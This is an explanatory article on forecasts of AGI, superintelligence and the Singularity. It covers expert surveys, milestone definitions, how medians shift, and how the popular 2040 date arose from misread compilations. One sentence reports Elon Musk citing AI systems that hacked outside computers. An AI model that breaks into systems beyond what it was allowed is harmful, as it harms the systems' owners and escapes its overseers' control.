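# Forecasts of Superintelligence and the Singularity: the 2040 Date, How Predictions Have Shifted, and Why They Disagree

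## What is being forecast and how to read a date

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Researchers, forecasters, company heads and journalists have published them since the 1960s. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, or superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of it. Others concern the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after.

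Published dates differ widely. Popular summaries tend to give dates around 2040. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026), which draws on a compilation of 9,800 predictions, reports a consensus among academic researchers of a 50% chance of AGI between 2040 and 2050. In November 2026, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected AI that can take over AI research in 2027. They write for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*.

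The forecasts differ partly because they concern different events, use different probabilities and assume different conditions. These differences don't explain the whole gap. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

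### Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument that connects these events. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

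"Unquestionably" is too strong. By definition the machine can design a better successor, but the definition does not set how long each redesign takes. Suppose the first takes twelve months and every later one takes half as long as the one before. Then any number of redesigns fits inside two years, and the word "explosion" is apt. If each redesign instead takes 50% longer than the one before, because the easy improvements are made first, the fifth alone takes about five years. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes forecasting whether AI will soon automate AI research from forecasting whether progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The second depends on how strong the feedback loop is when computing power stays fixed.

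The argument contains no date either. Good separately judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015), a catalogue by the research group AI Impacts, includes a narrower guess he made in 1970, of 1993 give or take a decade.

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity", but he apparently had ordinary progress in mind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word to superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" and listed four possible ways of reaching it, only some of which are AI in the usual sense: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between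 people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge's essay contains two forecasts, and later writers quote whichever suits them. In the abstract, Vinge predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, which would be by 2023. In the body, he noted the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year claims for thirty years, and so gave a range: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave no probability for this range, which he based largely on the steady growth of computer hardware. He also made an allowance for software, because he expected "lots of false starts" there and thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

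### The milestones

Current forecasters mostly avoid the word Singularity and pick narrower events. The table runs roughly from easier to harder.

| Milestone | The test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Whether AI can decide which research is worth doing |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | How good the AI is outside AI research |
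| AGI | AI matches people across most cognitive work | Which tasks count, and which people set the standard |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Whether anyone uses them to do it |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Whether employers have done so |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Physical work |
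| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Whether it goes on improving, and how fast |
| Singularity | Machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee later events | How anyone would know it had happened |

The tests for AC and SAR depend on what a company would choose, which makes them more concrete than "human-level" but a little odd. Read literally, the AC test compares losing the engineers with losing the AI, so a company could pass it while its engineers were still doing useful work. Coding is also only part of research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noted in November 2026 that much of the discussion treats "research taste", the judgement about which ideas to pursue, as the main thing AI companies still need people for.

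The milestones in the middle of the table are not in strict order of difficulty, because HLMI has more than one definition. An older one, which Sarma and colleagues quote, requires only that machines carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is clearly easier than TED-AI. The large surveys of AI researchers use the stricter wording in the table, under which machines must also beat people at plumbing and nursing, and do it more cheaply. A forecaster could, without contradiction, expect TED-AI ten years before HLMI in this stricter sense.

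The term AGI is even looser. OpenAI's charter describes it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another definition in the RAND review compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains and gives a percentage score, which was 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. A forecast of "AGI by 2035" is hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which definition they are using.

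A forecaster's date can depend heavily on the milestone. The median date is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had a median of late 2029 for AC and December 2030 for TED-AI. His colleague Eli Lifland had early 2032 and January 2035. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records the AC dates, which both forecasters then moved earlier, and its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the TED-AI dates. If a journalist called both milestones "human-level AI", Lifland's reported date could shift by three years even though his views had not changed. The November 2026 forecast also varies by milestone. Lifland and colleagues thought SAR likely in 2027, but their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

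The claims at the far end of the table use the word "singularity" without giving any test for it. In 2026 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both said that the singularity had arrived or might have. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. Those abilities are striking, but they don't establish Vinge's Singularity, which is a claim about the whole course of events. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined their terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the moment to falling past the horizon of a black hole, where everything still looks the same to the person falling. If Bostrom is right, the date of a Singularity would be hard to check even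 afterwards.

### Possible, in use, and visible in the economy

A forecast can be about a capability's existence, its adoption or its effects, which Sarma and colleagues treat as three separate stages. A capability exists once some AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people have worked it into widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when productivity, labour markets or national security measurably change. Some terms refer only to this last stage, such as "transformative AI", which means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

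The stages can be decades apart. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. AI may well spread faster, since companies deliver software over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Even so, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on employment until 2045 can both be right.

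The 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). Both dates concern feasibility. The FAOL question asks when machines *could* automate every occupation, whether or not anyone has used them to do so. The 69-year gap comes largely from how respondents react to being asked about tasks or about occupations, and it does not measure adoption. The RAND review, however, treats FAOL as a milestone that requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the gap look like the time society needs to adopt the technology.

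### Reading a median

At the start of 2024, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2047. This forecast leaves an even chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2047, though people often misreport it as "AGI by 2047 at the latest".

Those two numbers also leave a good deal unsaid. Here is one full forecast that agrees with them:

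| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in the period | Average per year | Total by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2027 | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 2028–2032 | 15% | 3% | 25% |
| 2033–2047 | 25% | 1.7% | 50% |
| 2048–2100 | 40% | 0.75% | 90% |
| After 2100, or never | 10% | – | 100% |

The median is 2047. The most likely single year, or mode, falls in 2028–2032, when each year has a 3% chance, compared with 1.7% for 2047. The 90% year, the closest this forecast comes to a latest date, is 2100, which still leaves a 10% chance that AGI has not arrived by then. Another forecaster could give the same 10% and 50% years but have no 90% year, because they think there is a 20% chance that nobody ever builds AGI.

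The mode and the median usually differ when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, and the press has made errors by confusing them. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, showed events in the year its authors considered most likely. Their medians were later, with Kokotajlo's at 2028 and Lifland's at 2031. When the AI Futures Project published new figures around the end of the year, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians and reported a delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to December 2030, but from 2028 rather than 2027. Some of the coverage also implied that the group had been confident about 2027, and the group pointed out in reply that it never had been.

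Medians can also move without any new evidence about AI. The forecaster in the table gives a 90% chance that AGI will not arrive before 2028. If it doesn't, the forecast has hardly failed, but the 10% assigned to those years is gone and the remaining 90% has to be rescaled to 100%. The chance of AGI by 2047 drops from 50% to 40/90, or about 44%, and the median moves to roughly 2054. A steady drift of a few years later can therefore result from rescaling alone, but a jump of ten years towards the present means that the forecaster has changed their mind about something.

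The phrase "as soon as" in Croxton's headline marks the early edge of a range, and the median may be many years later. Mowshowitz, for example, saw a substantial chance of an SAR (somewhat under 50%) or even a TED-AI in 2027, but objected to people who treated full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### What the date assumes

Nearly every published date is conditional. The surveys of AI researchers ask respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and technical progress continue on their present course, and list what could change that course: a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash, or regulation. The November 2026 forecast of an SAR in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the same forecasters were urging companies to slow down. The forecast would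 not have been wrong if the companies did so and no SAR appeared in 2027.

To turn a conditional forecast into an overall one, a reader has to account for how likely the condition is. Suppose someone gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. This person can call SAR likely in 2027 if nobody slows development and still think it less likely than not overall.

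A forecast can also depend on more than one condition. A toy model by Tom Davidson, one of several simple models that Lifland and colleagues consulted, gives superintelligence in around a year, but only if software improvements alone, without more chips, can sustain the feedback loop. This is the step missing from Good's argument, stated here as an explicit assumption.

Vinge saw less need for a condition about restraint. He argued in his 1993 essay that each advance in automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. For a forecaster who agrees, the condition "no deliberate slowdown" makes little difference to the date. A forecaster who expects governments or companies to slow development will expect the actual date to be a good deal later than the conditional one.

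## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

The published forecasts with the most respondents come from a series of surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016. Grace and her colleagues ask researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do everything that people do. The questions have hardly changed between rounds, so changes in the answers should mostly reflect changes in opinion.

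At the start of 2026, the newest published results were still from the October 2023 survey. Grace ran another round in 2024, but when she posted AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method on 31 October 2025, the 2024 results were "coming soon". A few months later, Sarma and colleagues used the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts.

Publication dates can mislead because some surveys were published years after they were run. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 answers in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out under the same title in October 2025, so citing it as a 2025 survey misdates the opinions by two years. Müller and Bostrom (2025) posted *Future progress in artificial intelligence* online in August 2025 but ran the survey in 2012 and 2013.

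### Who answered

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | Everyone who published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML in 2015 | A random half of those who published at the same two conferences in 2021 | Everyone with a findable email address who published at any of six venues in 2022 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Answers to the HLMI question | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
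| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Far fewer people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than took the survey, because the organisers gave each person a random selection of questions to keep the survey short. Hardly anyone skipped a question they saw.

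A 15% response rate is fairly normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, and about 10% is typical when organisers invite more than 20,000 people. The response rate matters less than whether the people who replied hold different views from those who didn't. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so recipients had little reason to accept or refuse because of their opinions, and in 2023 the organisers paid respondents $50 each.

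Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Highly cited researchers also replied less often. Most of these traits had no significant relationship with the HLMI date they forecast. The shortage of industry researchers is still a slight concern, since people inside the leading companies see new systems first.

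Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts or alarmists are unlikely to dominate the sample. Most of the dates therefore come from experts in AI research who have not spent much time on the question.

### How three answers become a date

The HLMI question uses the strict definition, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

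Each respondent then gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them saw a fixed-probabilities question, which asks how many years it will take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others saw a fixed-years question, which asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The last figure was meant to be 50, as it was for the other milestones. Someone made a slip in an earlier round, and the organisers kept it for consistency.)

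Three points do not make a full forecast, so the analysts fit a smooth curve to them. They use the cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}\int_0^t x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

Here *t* is the number of years from the survey, *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. For each respondent, the analysts choose the *k* and *θ* that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the three points. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 50. A curve with *k* = 3 and *θ* = 9.3 passes within half a year of all three points and provides a value for every other year, such as 36% at 20 years.

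The gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't exactly represent a 20% chance that nobody ever builds HLMI. When respondents in 2023 wrote "never", the analysts entered 100 million years, and they report that the choice of number made no difference to the results. They also discarded answers in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible. About 200 people had given at least one such answer.

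The analysts then average the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The published 50% date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%, which can differ a good deal from the average of people's own 50% dates. If a second respondent joined the example above with dates three times as far away (30, 75 and 150 years), the average of the two 50% dates would be 50 years, but the averaged curve would reach 50% after about 41. It would reach 10% after about 14 years, and more than nine-tenths of that 10% would come from the first respondent.

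The published 10% date therefore depends more on the researchers who expect HLMI early than on the typical researcher. If a fifth of the respondents had given HLMI a 50% chance by 2027 and everyone else had given it no chance, the survey would have reported a 10% chance by 2027. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data and the code he released, which may help readers who would rather combine the answers some other way.

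### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. (Some articles give 2059 for the 2022 survey, the figure before small corrections to the code and data.) In the fourteen months to October 2023, it moved by thirteen years, to 2047. The 10% date moved by only two years over the same period, from 2029 to 2027, but it was seven years away in 2022 and could not have moved much further.

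Neither the change in who was surveyed nor chance explains the jump. The organisers added four venues in 2023, but HLMI dates from people who had published at the original two differed from the rest by about three months. Among people who saw the fixed-probabilities question, the average time to a 50% chance of HLMI, excluding the most extreme answers, fell by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years.

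Puzzlingly, the same researchers hardly changed their forecasts for particular tasks. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and winning a mathematics competition. The 50% dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 moving later.

Part of the difference arises because respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, and a date that close can't move thirteen years earlier. The two changes are much more alike in proportion. If researchers in 2022 expected a task in 2030, and researchers in 2023 expected it in 2029, the wait fell from eight years to six, a cut of a quarter. The wait for HLMI fell from about 37 years to 24, a cut of about a third.

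Scale alone can't explain the shifts, though, because forecasts for some distant tasks barely moved. In 2023 respondents thought it would be 22 years before AI could routinely prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, practically unchanged from 2022. The confidence interval is about seven years either way, too narrow to hide a fall like the one for HLMI. The forecast for writing a bestselling novel moved about six years closer on the same measure.

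Researchers also do not seem to derive their HLMI dates from their dates for individual tasks. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds, while HLMI had an earlier one.

A more likely explanation is that researchers saw how general a single AI system could be. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first versions of Claude all came out between the two surveys. A system that can write essays, answer factual questions and produce working code is evidence that reaching HLMI will take fewer separate breakthroughs than people had thought, though it is weak evidence about physical tasks such as laundry. The same months also brought two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI and a surge of government interest in regulation, which may have made early dates more respectable. The survey can't separate the two explanations because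 it had no question about why people had changed their minds, and it compares two groups of researchers instead of following the same individuals.

### Two ways of asking the same question

In 2023, respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities question gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, or by 2040, while those who saw the fixed-years question gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, or by 2057.

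The two questions are logically the same. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 should give it slightly more than 50% by 2043. The organisers assigned the questions at random to groups of more than 800 people each, so the difference must come almost entirely from the wording. The fixed-years question also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, and they don't explain why the two differ. The wording of each version may influence the answers. Asking when HLMI will be 90% likely implies that there is such a year, and people may feel silly writing down 300. Asking about the chance within ten years invites a small number, and the respondent then has to work upwards from there. The curve-fitting may matter too. The furthest date in the fixed-years version is 40 years away, so if a sceptic gives HLMI a 30% chance by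 then, their 50% date comes from the shape of the gamma curve rather than from an answer they gave.

The analysts get 2047 by giving the two versions equal weight. This is reasonable when nobody knows which version is better, but it means the headline date depends partly on the survey's design. With only one version, the same researchers in the same month would have produced a headline date of 2040 or 2057.

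The drop in forecasts between 2022 and 2023 is much more reliable than either forecast date, because both surveys used the same mixture of questions. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37.

The survey also contains a rougher third estimate. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If each area continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is probably an overestimate for those areas, because most respondents said that progress had sped up during their careers. But the estimate covers only the areas that respondents work in, while HLMI requires every task.

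### Where respondents studied

Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI sooner. In 2023 their 50% date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. Grace and colleagues found a much larger gap in 2016, when the 50% date was 30 years away for researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 years away for those who had studied in North America. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because the 2023 survey compared Asia with the rest of the world and the 2016 figures compare it with North America alone.

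Unlike region, seniority and citation count made no significant difference to the forecasts. Nobody has explained the regional gap. Where a researcher took an undergraduate degree is only a rough indicator of where they come from, and many who studied in Asia now work elsewhere, so the gap probably doesn't come from what they see in their laboratories.

Because of this gap, the combined date depends on who replies. In 2023, people from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they made up nearly two-fifths of those who answered the HLMI question and gave a region. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the combined date about half a year earlier, a much smaller change than the one caused by the question's wording.

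### What happens after HLMI

The surveys also put a version of Good's argument to respondents. It says that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that this had an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. Two further questions asked how likely particular outcomes were 2 years and 30 years after HLMI:

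| Median probability in 2023 | 2 years after HLMI | 30 years after HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The median answers were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, except that the 60% figure was 50% in 2016. Researchers moved their forecast for HLMI thirteen years earlier without changing their view of what would follow it.

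The answers are not fully consistent. One might expect respondents who give the argument for a five-year explosion an even chance of being right to put the chance of a dramatic speed-up after two years above 20%. Part of the gap is reasonable, because five years is longer than two and the argument is only that the loop "could" have this effect. Respondents may also find it easier to agree with an argument than to put a number on its conclusion.

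The last row of the table is the closest these surveys come to a date for superintelligence. A straight line between 10% at two years and 60% at thirty crosses 50% after about 24 years, and adding that to 2047 gives the early 2070s. This estimate is very loose because it combines medians from different questions, and it is probably too late because HLMI, unlike superintelligence, includes physical work.

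### Surveys by other researchers

Toby Walsh put an almost identical HLMI question to a broader group in 2017. The median roboticist gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2065, and the median AI expert by 2061. Grace and colleagues compared these dates with 2057 for their own 2016 respondents, although their headline forecast of 45 years from 2016 gives 2061. The two surveys agree closely on either figure, which suggests that machine-learning researchers' forecasts were similar to those of other AI specialists at the time.

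Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed researchers in late 2019, between Grace's first two rounds. They received 524 replies to 2,652 invitations and resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, which Grace's own comparisons do not do. But they changed the definition so that machines need to manage "every or almost every task" that people can do now, and the word "almost" could exclude the tasks that machines take longest to master. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says that the rewording makes much of the 2019 data hard to compare with the rest of the series.

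Müller and Bostrom used the older definition, which is even looser because it covers only most professions. Charting all these surveys as one line would therefore mix changes in opinion with changes in the question.

### Opinion and forecasting skill

The 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds are good evidence of how opinion in the field has changed, because similar groups of researchers answered nearly identical questions each time. Any bias from the wording is probably much the same in each round, so most of it cancels when the rounds are compared.

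Averaging many guesses helps when individual errors point in different directions and balance out. The gap between answers to the two versions of the question shows that some errors are shared, so averaging does not remove them from the 2047 estimate. At least one group of more than 800 researchers was, on average, many years away from the truth, and surveying more people would not have fixed this. The 2023 survey had a much narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one because the average researcher's view was estimated more precisely, but researchers disagreed with each other as much as before.

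There is no particular reason to expect AI researchers to be good at forecasting. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and cite research in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. In their favour, researchers know the technology, and long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware has been surprisingly regular. Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that the forecasts are rough estimates but still worth having, because governments will act on somebody's guess anyway.

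*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* checks some of the shorter-range forecasts by judging which of the 2016 milestones had become feasible by February 2023. Even a good score would be weak evidence about HLMI, because the forecast dates for tasks and for HLMI have moved together so little. Until the 2024 results appear, the most recent HLMI date in the series is the one researchers gave in October 2023, after their collective answer had changed by thirteen years.

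## Where the date 2040 comes from

The 2023 survey produced a median of 2047 for HLMI, but popular articles often credit the same researchers with a date of 2040. Many of these articles draw on a web page by the consultancy AIMultiple, which collects published predictions about AGI. AIMultiple has revised the page many times since publishing it in mid-2017, so the date a journalist takes from it depends on when they read it.

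### One page, four headline dates

| Version | Predictions counted | Headline date | Date given for the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1,700 | Before the end of the century | Not yet included |
| 2 May 2025 | 8,590 | Around 2040 | 2040 |
| 25 February 2026 | 9,800 | In the 2040s | 2040 |
| 9 November 2026 | 10,000 | Late 2020s to early 2030s | 2047 |

The earliest of these versions, AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?*, covered five surveys, the newest from 2022. Cem Dilmegani, the firm's principal analyst, later added the 2023 survey and forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public. Dilmegani's May 2025 version, *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, has the date 2040 at the top.

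Between February and November 2026, the headline date moved roughly ten years earlier, while the survey evidence below it moved later. The November version of Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* gives a date for the 2023 survey that is seven years later than before, and adds a spring 2026 expert panel with a median of 2050. The new headline is much closer to the platform forecasts on the page, which run from 2028 to 2034, and to the dates given by company heads such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. The headline changed mainly in whose forecasts it reflected, though a reader comparing the two versions could conclude that researchers had changed their minds.

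### What the thousands of predictions are

In the May 2025 version, the total of 8,590 consists of 5,288 survey participants, 3,290 answers on Metaculus and 12 named individuals.

The Metaculus answers come from four questions, with 1,563, 1,474, 172 and 81 participants. Many people probably answered more than one. Metaculus publishes one combined forecast per question, so these 3,290 predictions produce four dates.

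Most of the rest come from a few surveys. Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, in its February 2026 version, covers eight:

| Survey year | People counted | Event | 50% date as listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 | AGI | Around 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 550 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2018 | 165 | Machines do 99% of paid tasks at least as well as an average person | 2068 |
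| 2019 | 296 | Machines beat the median worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2019 | 32 | The singularity | None (45% of respondents said before 2060) |
| 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2040 |

The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys belong to one series by Grace and colleagues and supply 78% of the 4,932 people in the table. The page counts all 3,868 people who took them, although only 2,434 answered the HLMI question. For 2012–13 it counts the roughly 550 people Müller and Bostrom invited, of whom about 170 replied. With these corrections, the eight surveys contain at most about 3,100 forecasts. The 2025 version also listed a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Dilmegani noted there that the survey had not asked for a date.

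Including more predictions makes an average more precise only if each one adds separate information about the same event, and here the events differ. On the page's chart, Dilmegani plots a weighted average for each year, with separate lines for surveys, individuals and platforms. Two of the Metaculus questions, which he lists under 2020, concern a "weakly general" AI (forecast for 2026) and a "general" one (2030). If he weights them by number of participants, their average is about 2028, which matches neither forecast.

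The same problem affects the survey line. In May 2026 a reader asked why scientists had expected AGI in 2045 when asked in 2012 but in 2068 when asked in 2018. Sıla Ermut, an analyst at AIMultiple, replied that by 2018 researchers had probably come to appreciate how hard general intelligence is. The table suggests a simpler explanation. The 2045 date is the midpoint of the 2012–13 range, and the 2068 date is the median of the 2018 survey, which asked different people about a much harder event. The 23-year gap therefore doesn't require any group of researchers to have changed its mind.

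### AGI and the Singularity as one event

AIMultiple equated AGI with the singularity in the early 2024 version of its article, which describes the singularity as "also called Artificial General Intelligence". A reader asked that January, "Are you calling the realization of AGI the singularity?" In the November 2026 version, Dilmegani writes that people use "AGI" and "superintelligence" for the same event as the singularity, but a few lines later defines superintelligence as a stage beyond AGI.

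The term a forecast uses can change its date by more than a decade. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029 and a Singularity for about 2045, according to AI Impacts' catalogue of forecasts. Dilmegani's November list of individual predictions includes only Kurzweil's 2045 date, alongside Hassabis's date for AGI and the MIT professor Patrick Winston's for human-level intelligence, although Kurzweil's date for AGI would be sixteen years earlier.

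This mixing causes the opposite error with the surveys. An article that gives 2040 or 2047 as the survey date for the Singularity leaves out everything that would have to happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the surveyed researchers did not expect those later developments to happen quickly.

### The 2023 survey and the seventeen years

Dilmegani wrote in May 2025 that the 2023 survey forecast high-level machine intelligence "until 2040", citing AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). That page puts the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 at 50% and does not give the date 2040.

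The survey does, however, include a result that matches 2040. Grace and colleagues put the answer to the fixed-probabilities question at 17 years from 2023. This could well be Dilmegani's source, but the 17-year figure isn't on the page he cited, and he shows no calculation. He could also have misread a graph, or carried over the 2040 date from Müller and Bostrom's survey.

If the 17 years are the source, AIMultiple reported half of the experiment and left out the fixed-years answer of 2057.

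The correction in November 2026 introduced a small error. Dilmegani now writes that most surveys put the 50% date between 2047 and 2061; the range used to begin at 2040. But the page still includes Müller and Bostrom's range of 2040 to 2050, which starts seven years before the new lower limit.

### What the press made of it

Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, an article on the February 2025 update of the compilation, says the 2023 survey suggests that AGI will arrive "by 2040 at the latest". This treats a median as a latest date. The researchers' combined forecast put the chance of HLMI arriving by 2040 below 50%.

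The article also reports a 50% probability of human-level AI "at some point between 2040 and 2061", based on averaging the data. Dilmegani meant that the surveys' 50% dates ranged from 2040 to 2061, not that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within that period. Live Science added that the new analysis had taken twenty years off earlier predictions, but with the correct 2023 date the change from 2060 is thirteen years.

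A magazine story from the same year gave a much earlier date based on the same 8,590 predictions. The story is preserved in a blog post by intuitivefred888 (2025), *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest*. The six-month figure comes from one person, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The story later reports that most of the forecasters expected AGI within the next half-century.

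According to ABC Money's 2026 version, the consensus among academic researchers is a 50% chance between 2040 and 2050. This may paraphrase AIMultiple's "in 2040s", but the only survey on the page with that exact range is Müller and Bostrom's. If that survey is the source, the consensus ABC Money presented as current was more than twelve years old.

### Patrick Winston's twenty years

One of the individual predictions is 2040, from Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1972 to 1997. In November 2021 a reader named Isaac posted Winston's actual words in the comments. Winston had said that for fifty years people had been promising human-level intelligence in twenty years, and that he was "ok with it" because it would eventually be true. Pressed for a date, he said "with a knife at my throat, I would say 20 years", for the same reason.

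Winston was making fun of a forecast that is always twenty years away, so his remark can't be tied to a calendar year. Even taken literally, it would give 2039 at the latest, because he died in 2019.

Dilmegani answered the reader the same day, agreed that AIMultiple should have read the source more carefully, and reworded the entry. Five years later, the list still gives 2040 as Winston's date, with a note that he thought the date was hard to estimate.

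### Older routes to the same date

Müller and Bostrom's survey is a better-documented source of the 2040 date. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, assuming no major disruption to science.

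The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The 50% date is 2040 largely because people at the AGI conferences, the largest group of respondents, gave a median of 2040. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050, which explains the summary "2040 to 2050". People who attend a conference on AGI have presumably decided that AGI is worth working on, so they are more likely than most researchers to expect it soon.

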